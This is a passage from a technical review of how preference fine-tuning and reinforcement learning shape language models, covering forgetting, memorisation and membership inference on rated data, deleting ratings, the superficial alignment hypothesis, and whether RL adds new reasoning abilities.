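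Lee and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that modest further training can undo some trained restraints. This suggests that the original training suppressed the restrained behaviour rather than deleting it. If the network had lost everything it needed to produce the behaviour, it would have to relearn it from scratch.

A model can almost stop giving a response without losing the ability to give it. Lowering a response's logit by 7 makes it about 1,100 times less likely relative to the alternatives, and raising the logit by 7 reverses the change. The calculations that produce the text can stay intact. So a behaviour that never appears in tests may still be present in the weights.

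Quick recovery of a behaviour doesn't prove that the calculations behind it all survived, because a capable model also learns new things quickly. A fair test would be to give the same further training to a similar model that never had the behaviour, and compare how fast the two models acquire it. The answer may also differ between behaviours, since training could suppress one and damage the calculations behind another.

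### Reading the feedback from activations

Researchers have also tried to find what a model learned from feedback by looking at its activations. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2024) define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that comes from fine-tuning and improves the model's results on the fine-tuning task. They wanted to know whether these patterns match the feedback the model was trained on.

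In one experiment, researchers trained small models with PPO to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew the correct feedback for each word. In two other experiments, they used DPO, once on the Anthropic-HH preference data and once on data in which the more toxic response counted as better. The models had between 70 million and 2 billion weights.

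For each model, the researchers picked the five layers whose neurons had changed most and trained sparse autoencoders to describe the activations as features. They then wrote sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They treated the distance between the features for "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit reward for "great", and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative reward for "awful". Finally, they trained a probe to predict these values from the features and compared its predictions with the real feedback. If the probe gave a negative score to a word that people had rated as positive, that would suggest the model had learned something different from the ratings.

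To check the probes, the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe the autoencoder's features and decide which were relevant to the fine-tuning task. They report that the probes relied on features similar to the ones GPT-4 chose. This agreement between two ways of reading the activations doesn't show that the features cause the model's behaviour. GPT-4's descriptions could be wrong, and the researchers had decided in advance which sentences counted as positive or negative. A pre-trained model also distinguishes "great" from "awful" before any fine-tuning, so to show that the feedback created the pattern, the researchers would need the same probe to give different results on the original model. They also focused on five layers, so they could have missed part of the change if it is spread as widely as Yang and colleagues found for toxicity.

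### What a model forgets

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that nobody meant to change. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget under SFT and under reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward based on success or failure and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task. For the language models, they measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

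Scores on the old benchmarks hardly fell as the model improved on the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most of all after training on mathematics.

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a task often has many correct solutions. Suppose a network must say whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even number counts as a correct answer. For an image of a 4, it starts with a probability of 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "3". The table shows two ways for it to become always correct:

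| Policy | "4" | "8" | "3" | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Closest correct policy | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Always answers "8" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.204 |

Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely, so the network tends to stay near the solution closest to where it started. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves the network towards whatever answers the examples contain, even if every answer is "8".

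Shenfeld and colleagues used a task like this to measure the link between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and tested how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and one curve fit the results from both training methods. They calculated the divergence with the two policies in the opposite order to the KL penalty formula, and this order predicted forgetting slightly better. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Lambert quotes the 0.96 in his textbook, but it applies only to the small network.

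The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. A network could change a lot without forgetting much, or forget after a small change. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities simply because it changes fewer weights.

The training method didn't determine how much the network forgot, either. When the researchers used SFT with the labels that kept the small network as close as possible to its starting point, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Another group had suggested that GRPO's advantage comes from training against wrong answers, so the researchers tested a version that trained only on the model's own correct answers. The model forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO, also trains against wrong answers, but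 in this test it used responses that the model hadn't written itself, and the model forgot about as much as it did with SFT.

The SimPO result matters for preference fine-tuning because developers often run DPO on responses the current model did not write. RLHF with a reward model, which trains on fresh samples from the current model, should be closer to the GRPO case. But the experiments used automatic measures of success instead of human ratings, and the largest model tested had 7 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger KL divergence on a new task would damage old abilities, or whether this link holds in the largest models.

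## Are the rated examples stored in the model?

Fine-tuning can make a model forget some of what it knew, but it might also make the model memorize rated examples. It matters whether someone with access to the finished model could recover these examples, because the conversations may contain private details and companies spend a lot of money on ratings. Whether the examples are stored depends on what "stored" means and on which training method used the ratings.

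### What "stored" can mean

A fine-tuned model's weights do not store the rated conversations in the literal sense, as records the model can look up, because training discards each example after using it. Some chat services let a model look up a user's past conversations, but they keep those in a database outside the network.

A model may still be able to reproduce an example from its weights. The usual test gives the model the first part of a training example and checks whether it continues with the rest. Copies are often slightly off, so many researchers also accept near copies. They count how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and divide by the length of the longer text. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as a copy if this edit distance is at most 0.1. Adding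 a full stop to "See a dentist this week" gives 1/24, or 0.04, which counts as a copy, while changing "this" to "next" gives 4/23, or 0.17, which doesn't.

A model's output can match a training example without the model having memorised it. Any competent model will close the bracket after "range(10", even if it has never seen that line of code. Pappu and colleagues therefore use a counterfactual definition, in which a model has memorised an example if it reproduces the example and a control model trained without that example does not.

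A model can also reproduce the meaning of an example in different words, which edit distance misses. Or it may never reproduce the example, but still give it a higher probability than it would have without training on it. Someone who already has the text could then infer that the model trained on it, which is called membership inference.

### How much a model can hold

For comparison, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation during pre-training in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gives a text probability p, a compression program using the model needs −log₂ p bits to encode the text, so more probable texts have shorter codes.

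The researchers trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can encode them in fewer bits only by storing information about them. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, its weights must hold the other 604.

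As the training sets grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 in an experiment with random labels.

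At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. Olmo 3's pre-training used 5.93 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.004 bits per token. This is a rough estimate, because the models trained on random data had at most about 20 million weights. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the model can't hold more than a small fraction of its training text word for word.

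We can't tell from that average which texts a model has stored. Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, they completed training sequences hardly more often than sequences they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from text that was easy to predict. Real pre-training data contains more duplicates, which give a model more chances to store the repeated documents.

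Membership tests also got harder as the training set grew relative to the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues used a formula based on these results to predict that a standard test would do no better than guessing on an average text if the model had trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. They checked the formula on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and most of its predictions were close. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model trained on about 850 tokens per weight.

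If each of Olmo 3's 259,922 preference pairs left one bit in the model, together they would take up about one part in 100,000 of its estimated capacity. Whether the model stores the rated examples therefore depends on how much information about each one the training signal carries, not on a lack of space.

### At most one bit per rating

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if one outcome is more likely than the other. When 73.1% of raters prefer the same response, a single choice carries 0.84 bits on average. When 95% do, it carries 0.29 bits.

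A response that the model learns to imitate carries much more information than a preference rating, because the model is trained to predict every token. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer carries 200 bits. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, the answer carries about 30 bits.

The same limit applies to reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that a policy that writes k responses to a prompt gets at most k bits of useful information from their rewards. The responses contain many more bits, but most are noise. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), nothing marks which parts of an example matter, so the model has to absorb the irrelevant details too. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, notes that a single pass-or-fail reward may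 come at the end of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Thinking Machines' blog post *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applied this argument to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. It predicted that a small adapter should be enough to hold the little information that reinforcement learning supplies. In its experiments, training small adapters worked as well for reinforcement learning as training all the weights, as predicted. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) repeats the study's rough calculation. A policy that writes 32 responses to each of 10,000 mathematics problems receives at most about 320,000 bits, while even the smallest kind of adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights.

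The argument limits the total information in the rewards, but it doesn't rule out memorising particular examples. The 320,000 bits equal 40 kilobytes, enough for several thousand words of plain text. Training can also make an entire text more likely if the policy often writes it and it earns a good reward, even though each reward carries only one bit.

The limit applies only to the rater's choice, not to the text of the responses. DPO trains the policy on the responses that people compared, while RLHF does not. Each pair in DPO therefore adds hundreds of bits of text to training along with one bit of preference. By this reasoning, DPO should leave more of the rated examples in the model than RLHF does, even when both use the same ratings.

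### Planted secrets

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested the information argument by measuring how many bits an adapter stored. They trained the same small adapter on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, using either SFT or GRPO. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and received a reward for each correct one, without any human ratings.

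One task was to read a detail from a personnel record given in the prompt. Among the 2,000 training prompts, the researchers hid questions about secret codes that did not appear in the prompt. The model could answer these only if it had stored the codes. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on new questions of the ordinary kind, but they differed on the secrets:

| Secret | Times in the training set | Bits in the secret | Bits stored by SFT | Bits stored by GRPO |
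|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code | 4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 1 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 4 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 16 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 0 |

Training made three passes over the data, so even the secret in the second row came up three times. During GRPO, the model never guessed an eight-digit number correctly, so it never received a reward for one. It did sometimes guess two-digit codes correctly. For each code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model wrote 1,536 answers, and between 0 and 10 of them were correct. On average, the probability of the right code rose from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 480, which is still lower than the 1 in 100 chance of a random guess. The probability rose more for codes that the model had guessed correctly more often.

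On a second task, adding three-digit numbers, GRPO did store some information about its training answers. The original model already got 77% of new sums right, and both methods raised this to about 94%. To separate skill from memory, Tan and colleagues measured how much more the training had shortened the codes for the 2,000 training answers than for 2,000 similar answers the model had not seen. They also trained adapters on other sums to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. SFT had stored about 193 bits about its training answers and GRPO about 57, both tiny amounts when spread over 2,000 examples. GRPO stored some information because the model often wrote the correct answer, and each reward made that whole answer more likely.

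The results fit the argument and its limits well, but they come from one small model and two artificial tasks. Training on human ratings might give different results, because a reward model gives partial credit, while the rewards in these tasks were all or nothing.

### Code that trained a reward model

Pappu and colleagues at Google followed training examples through every stage of RLHF. They used code-completion models, which suggest the next piece of code while a programmer types. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, wrote 6,554 Python examples. All the examples used a made-up software library, so a model could not have seen them in pre-training.

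In 1,489 examples, the researchers replaced a file path with one of 100 invented paths that looked like personal data, such as a path containing a folder named with someone's full name. They labelled these examples good and labelled another 1,503, which had ordinary file paths, bad. In the remaining 3,562 examples, all labelled good, the text to reproduce was a random line of code.

They then trained Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion weights, in two ways. In one run, it learned to imitate the examples directly. In the other, the examples trained a reward model, and a copy of Gemini Nano that had not seen them trained against its scores. This second copy received the prompts from the examples but not the lines that completed them. In separate runs, the researchers trained two Gemma models with IPO, the relative of DPO that steers towards a fixed target. This is how often each model reproduced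 its examples:

| Use of the examples | Ordinary code | Invented personal file paths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model for RLHF | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model had learned the examples well, but the policy learned hardly any of their text. The reward model gave high scores to the examples labelled good and low scores to those labelled bad, while a reward model that had not trained on them scored both groups about the same.

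The KL penalty might have kept the text out, so the researchers weakened it. The policy then produced only "#", the sign that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the ordinary code examples, all of which had a good label, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments high scores. The policy had learned a common feature of the examples without learning any one of them. The researchers then used a reward model trained only on the file-path examples, with the penalty still weak, and again found no clear case of memorisation.

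Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is a safer way to use sensitive preference data than training on it directly. The table supports this for ordinary code, where the gap is large. For the file paths, IPO was nearly as safe as RLHF, so direct training on preferences doesn't always lead to copying. The exact ratios are hard to interpret because the runs differed in other ways. IPO ran on Gemma models and RLHF on Gemini Nano. Direct fine-tuning made 18 passes over the data, compared with two in Olmo 3's SFT, and more repetition usually means more memorisation.

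The examples were synthetic and the researchers chose the labels, so the data included no human ratings. But they repeated the reward-model test with a larger policy, Gemini Pro, and with other data, including human-rated conversations from Anthropic-HH. The policy again reproduced very few of the examples.

### Prompts and earlier memories

RLHF also uses prompts that no one has rated. To test whether the policy memorises them, Pappu and colleagues split long prompts in two and checked whether it could produce the second part when given the first. After 70 passes of reinforcement learning over the same prompts, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them. A weaker KL penalty or a higher learning rate raised the rate, and Gemini Pro memorised slightly more than Gemini Nano, but the rate stayed below 1% in all their tests.

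RLHF can also leave in place examples the model had already memorised. The researchers first fine-tuned a model directly on the code, after which it could reproduce 319 of the ordinary examples. They then ran reinforcement learning without using those examples again. According to the paper's abstract, most examples memorised during fine-tuning remain memorised, but only 43% to 47% of the 319 ordinary examples did, depending on the KL penalty.

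The file paths fit the summary better. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with the strongest penalty, but 46.8% with a medium one and 12.6% with the weakest. The penalty keeps the policy close to the earlier model, so it also preserves what that model had memorised. A developer therefore can't rely on RLHF to remove a memorised text, especially with a strong penalty.

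### Detecting a rated pair

A model that can't reproduce a preference pair may still show signs of having trained on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built a membership test for preference data. For a prompt x with preferred response w and rejected response l, it calculates

Δ = π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) − π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)

These are the ratios in the DPO loss. Training raises the first ratio relative to the second, so pairs from the training set should tend to have a larger Δ than new pairs. Suppose that after DPO, one pair has ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, and another has 1.1 and 0.9. Their Δ values are 1.0 and 0.2, so the first pair is more likely to come from the training set.

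Feng and colleagues scored the test by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training pair gets a higher Δ than a randomly chosen new pair. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect detection. They used pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where users' votes decided which answer was better, and pairs of generated film reviews, where the more positive review counted as better.

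| Model | Data | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

After DPO, the test could pick out Stack Exchange pairs most of the time. After PPO, it did little better than guessing, even though PPO's reward model was also trained on preference data. The PPO version of Mistral got higher reward scores on Stack Exchange than the DPO version, so the privacy gain didn't lower quality.

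Even DPO left little trace of the film review pairs in Mistral. Preferring positive reviews is a simple rule, and Mistral could pick the better review over 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. Once a model has learned such a rule, it gets both training pairs and new pairs right, so the test can hardly distinguish them. Judging technical answers has no such simple rule, so the model gains more from fitting individual pairs. The smallest GPT-2 may have needed to fit more of them even on film reviews.

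The test can't recover a text, so the tester must already have the full pair. It also uses the reference model's probabilities, which companies with closed models don't usually publish, but a similar model can serve as a substitute. When Feng and colleagues used a related model of a different size as the reference for two OpenLLaMA models, the AUROC on Stack Exchange was 0.86 and 0.88, compared with 0.93 and 0.91 with the correct reference model. For people who rated private conversations, even the fact that a conversation was in the training set could be sensitive.

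### Reproduction in meaning

Barbero and colleagues question whether tests of exact copying detect most of what a model has memorised. They prompted open models to produce text like that used in fine-tuning, then searched the training data for the closest match to each output. To compare meanings, they used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted an output as memorised if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95 out of 1.

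OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights produced a multiple-choice mathematics problem with the same question and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The two had an embedding similarity of 0.986, but their similarity by edit distance was only 0.699, well short of the 0.9 that researchers often require. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by characters misses at least nine in ten of the cases that matching by meaning finds. Pappu and colleagues' limit of 0.1 is equally strict, so their low figures for RLHF could also exclude some reproduction in meaning.

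Similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact copy. Barbero and colleagues did not train a control model without the examples, so some matches may be problems that any model with the same pre-training would write. They found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training, or if the fine-tuning data contained many versions of it. Even outputs that they had not steered towards the fine-tuning data had an average embedding similarity of 0.857 to the nearest training example, compared with 0.892 for steered outputs. They chose the 0.95 cutoff by reading examples, and a different cutoff would change the number of matches.

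To test whether the outputs could replace the original SFT data, the team generated about 930,000 examples with an OLMo 2 model, cleaned them up with Gemini 2.5, and trained a base model on them. The new model did about as well as the original on several benchmarks, but it scored 50% on following precise instructions, compared with the original's 66%. Much of what the original model learned from the SFT data could therefore be recovered without that data. The original model need not have memorised each example for this to work, since a model that has learned a skill can also write new examples of it.

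These results for OLMo 2 are about SFT data. The team did not run the same search on its 378,000 preference pairs.

The more surprising result came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on mathematics problems. Barbero and colleagues found some of the training questions reproduced word for word among 100,000 of the model's outputs. PPO rewards the model for its answers, not for reproducing the questions. Yet training made the model more likely to produce many of them, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

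The researchers don't know why this happened. Those starting probabilities are high for whole questions. For a question of 30 tokens, 10⁻¹¹ is an average probability of about 0.43 per token, so the base model may have seen the question or many like it in pre-training. Solutions to mathematics problems also tend to repeat parts of the question, so rewarding a solution could make the question more likely.

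This result is compatible with the finding that fewer than 0.5% of RL prompts were memorised. Pappu and colleagues measured the share of prompts that a model could complete, while Barbero and colleagues searched many outputs for any matches and did not report a comparable share. But their result shows that a model trained on rewards can reproduce exact text from that training. An automatic check, rather than people, graded the answers, so the result is better evidence about the prompts in RLHF than about responses that people rated.

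### Deleting the ratings

The training method matters to someone whose conversation was in the data. If the developer used a response from that conversation for SFT, the model may be able to reproduce it. If the developer used DPO, the model may reproduce parts of the rated pair, and a tester who has the pair may be able to detect it. If the developer used the ratings only to train a reward model for RLHF, the policy is unlikely to reproduce the responses. The reward model may still show a clear trace of them, but a chat service doesn't need to give users access to that model.

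In all these cases, the developer may still have the original data. Pappu and colleagues point out that large companies often collect ratings from their users continuously, and that reward-model data usually contains the highest share of sensitive material. Anyone who obtained this data could read the conversations directly, which is much more reliable than trying to recover them by prompting the model.

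Deleting the files removes the full record and prevents further training on it. Training on the ratings has already changed the model's weights, and deletion does not reverse this, so the model's answers stay the same. The reward model also keeps what it learned, and developers can still use it to train new policies. If they fine-tune later models on the policy's answers, as OpenAI did before the goblins appeared in GPT-5.5, the effect of the ratings can spread to those models too.

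A developer could remove the effect of particular ratings by returning to the model from before preference fine-tuning and repeating that stage without them, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. With RLHF, this means training a new reward model and then a new policy. Removing one person's ratings would probably produce almost the same model. Even when Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 random pairs, the rate of harmful answers fell only slightly. Different examples can lead to the same weights, so an outsider couldn't confirm from the new weights alone that the developer had left out a particular rating.

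## How much of the behaviour comes from pre-training and how much from ratings?

Removing one person's ratings would barely change a model, but it could change a great deal if all the raters had chosen differently. The changes would depend on what the ratings are responsible for, and people use "comes from" in several ways when they trace a behaviour to a stage of training. They may mean the stage where the model learned to produce such a response at all, or whatever makes it give that response instead of another. They may also be asking what the model would do if the ratings had been different.

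### One refusal, three answers

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to read a neighbour's email, and it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The table gives invented probabilities for its possible responses. The last two columns reweight the reference model's probabilities using the formula for the optimum under the KL penalty, with β = 1. In one column raters prefer refusals by a reward gap of 2, and in the other they prefer help by the same gap.

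| Response | Base model | After SFT | Raters prefer refusals | Raters prefer help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.810 | 0.206 |
| Curt refusal | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| Help with the request | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.055 | 0.760 |
| Anything else, such as a second question | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model learned to write the polite refusal in pre-training, since the base model already produces it 2% of the time. All the training stages together explain why it gives that response instead of another. SFT raised the rate to 60%, and the ratings raised it to 81%. With the opposite ratings, the model would usually help, but its remaining refusals would still include six polite ones for every curt one, because neither group of raters cared about tone.

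The contributions of pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ratings to a single comparison add up when measured in log-odds. The log-odds of refusing rather than helping are −1.61 in the base model. SFT adds 2.46 and the ratings add 2.00, for a total of 2.85. Pre-training gave the model the words of the refusal but also made it unlikely to use them. The ratings add nothing to the log-odds of a polite refusal over a curt one. A single percentage for how much comes from ratings would therefore average over comparisons in which their share differs widely.

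Even the first answer needs qualifying, because a model that refuses well must also recognise which requests to refuse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites two studies that found internal features specific to fine-tuned models. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total, but they often related to behaviours like refusal.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

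In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on only 1,000 example responses, without any ratings, and it followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with users.

Lin and colleagues (2023) took answers from tuned models and checked, token by token, what the base model would have predicted at each position. Its predictions mostly matched the tuned models' tokens, and the differences were largely in style, such as connecting phrases and disclaimers. They also got a base model to follow instructions using a carefully designed prompt, without changing its weights.

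The base and tuned models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in how likely they are to write a whole answer. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to 190 tokens of a 200-token answer and 0.05 to the other ten. It is then about 3.6 trillion times less likely to write that answer than if it gave all 200 tokens a probability of 0.9. The comparison also gives the base model the tuned model's text up to each point. On its own, the base model might have started differently and never reached most of those positions.

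Early tokens can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that answered directly and sometimes wrongly. When given only the stylistic part of what a tuned model had learned, the base model opened with phrases such as "To find" and worked through the problem in steps, which led to more correct answers. It already had the knowledge needed for those answers, but the change of style made it more likely to use that knowledge.

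The hypothesis is hard to test while "knowledge" and "format" remain vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a length in bits. The complexity of a task T at a score δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. A program that can use a model's weights θ may be much shorter, and the saving measures what the model contributes:

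I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The program might contain compressed training examples, a small compressed adapter or a compressed prompt. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked, which gives an upper limit on that length. They tested SmolLM3 and two Olmo 3 models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 90,000 times as much space.

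The results also show that fine-tuning has a large effect. With only a pre-trained model, it typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. After the later stages of training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which is more than one bit for every weight in the smaller Olmo model, so these scores were possible after pre-training but not always easy to reach. The later stages included SFT, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

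If a model already gained its abilities in pre-training, a little fine-tuning should bring its performance close to its limit. Critics of this hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert, argue that many tasks need much more fine-tuning than that.

### Is style a trivial matter?

Lambert also objects to the word "superficial". In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, he writes that RLHF's early reputation as mere style transfer held it back. He argues that people value style for its own sake, and that style is closely tied to the information a text conveys. A book can become a bestseller, for example, by retelling what others have already written.

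One example compares how two versions of Tulu 3, each with 70 billion weights, answer a question about RLHF. The version from before preference fine-tuning answers in four plain paragraphs. The version trained with DPO gives similar information at greater length, with a numbered list and sections on applications and challenges. A reader looking for one fact might find it faster in the second answer, while someone who wanted a short explanation might prefer the first.

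Better style doesn't always make a better model. Lambert quotes the developers of an early Qwen model, who found that DPO improved its results with human judges but lowered its benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team preferred a version with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to versions that did best on chat tests.

The two sides partly mean different things by "superficial". A change that takes few bits to describe, such as one from helping to refusing, can still matter a great deal to users. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about the amount of information than as a claim about importance.

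### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If fine-tuning only selects among responses that a base model can already give, the base model should solve any problem that the tuned model solves, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar tests for code and questions about images. An automatic check supplied the reward.

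With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
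| Base | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A and almost removed its ability to solve problem B. A user who asks once is better off with the trained model, but it can solve fewer problems.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. The base models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.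 Yue and colleagues present their result as a limit of current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or more interaction with an environment might overcome it.

An early reply, *ProRL* (2025), argued that training for much longer lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure whether a solution that looks new was already in the pre-training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

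In this language, a rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another might replace "bc" with "a". The model was pre-trained on chains of such single steps. During reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it received a reward only if its steps were in the right format and the last letter was correct. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded the output limit, so the model needed shortcuts. After reinforcement learning, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules, and it reused such shortcuts on later problems.

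The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts improved it less. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

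The shortcuts were new, but the model built them from rules it had learned in pre-training. Other experiments tested how much a model must already know before reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning created new combinations of skills when the model had mastered the component skills. When it had not, the model from before reinforcement learning matched the trained one within 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), component skills were not enough. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts only if the earlier fine-tuning data had included some two-part examples.

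*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by measuring whether the starting model ever writes a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. A model that does both needs only to become more reliable. A model that knows the steps but never combines them gets no reward to learn from. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions had mastered every step but failed to improve for this reason. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions was enough to get reinforcement learning started.

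*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Results improved with both one attempt per problem and 256. The teacher supplied the new patterns, so the result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

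The dispute also depends on what counts as having an ability. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the base model could write every arithmetic pattern needed for a set of number puzzles, but it rarely wrote the pattern a given puzzle called for. After training, it wrote the patterns where they were needed. The base model could therefore already write the patterns, but training may have added the ability to choose when to use them.

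### From checkable answers to human ratings

All these experiments used tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. Part of the argument also applies directly to RLHF, because a reward model can't score a response that the policy never writes.

Pass@k measurements carry over less well to tasks like writing a letter of condolence, because they need a test of success and nobody has one for such a letter. If a reward model served as the test, a search through thousands of responses would also find some that the reward model scores too highly. Human raters can also prefer the less bad of two poor letters, so a policy can improve in small steps even if it has never written a good one.

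When the preferred responses in DPO come from a stronger model, as many did for Olmo 3, training includes text that the policy might never have written. This is more like distillation than reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers. Any new ability would come from the content of the responses, and the ratings would only mark which ones to favour.

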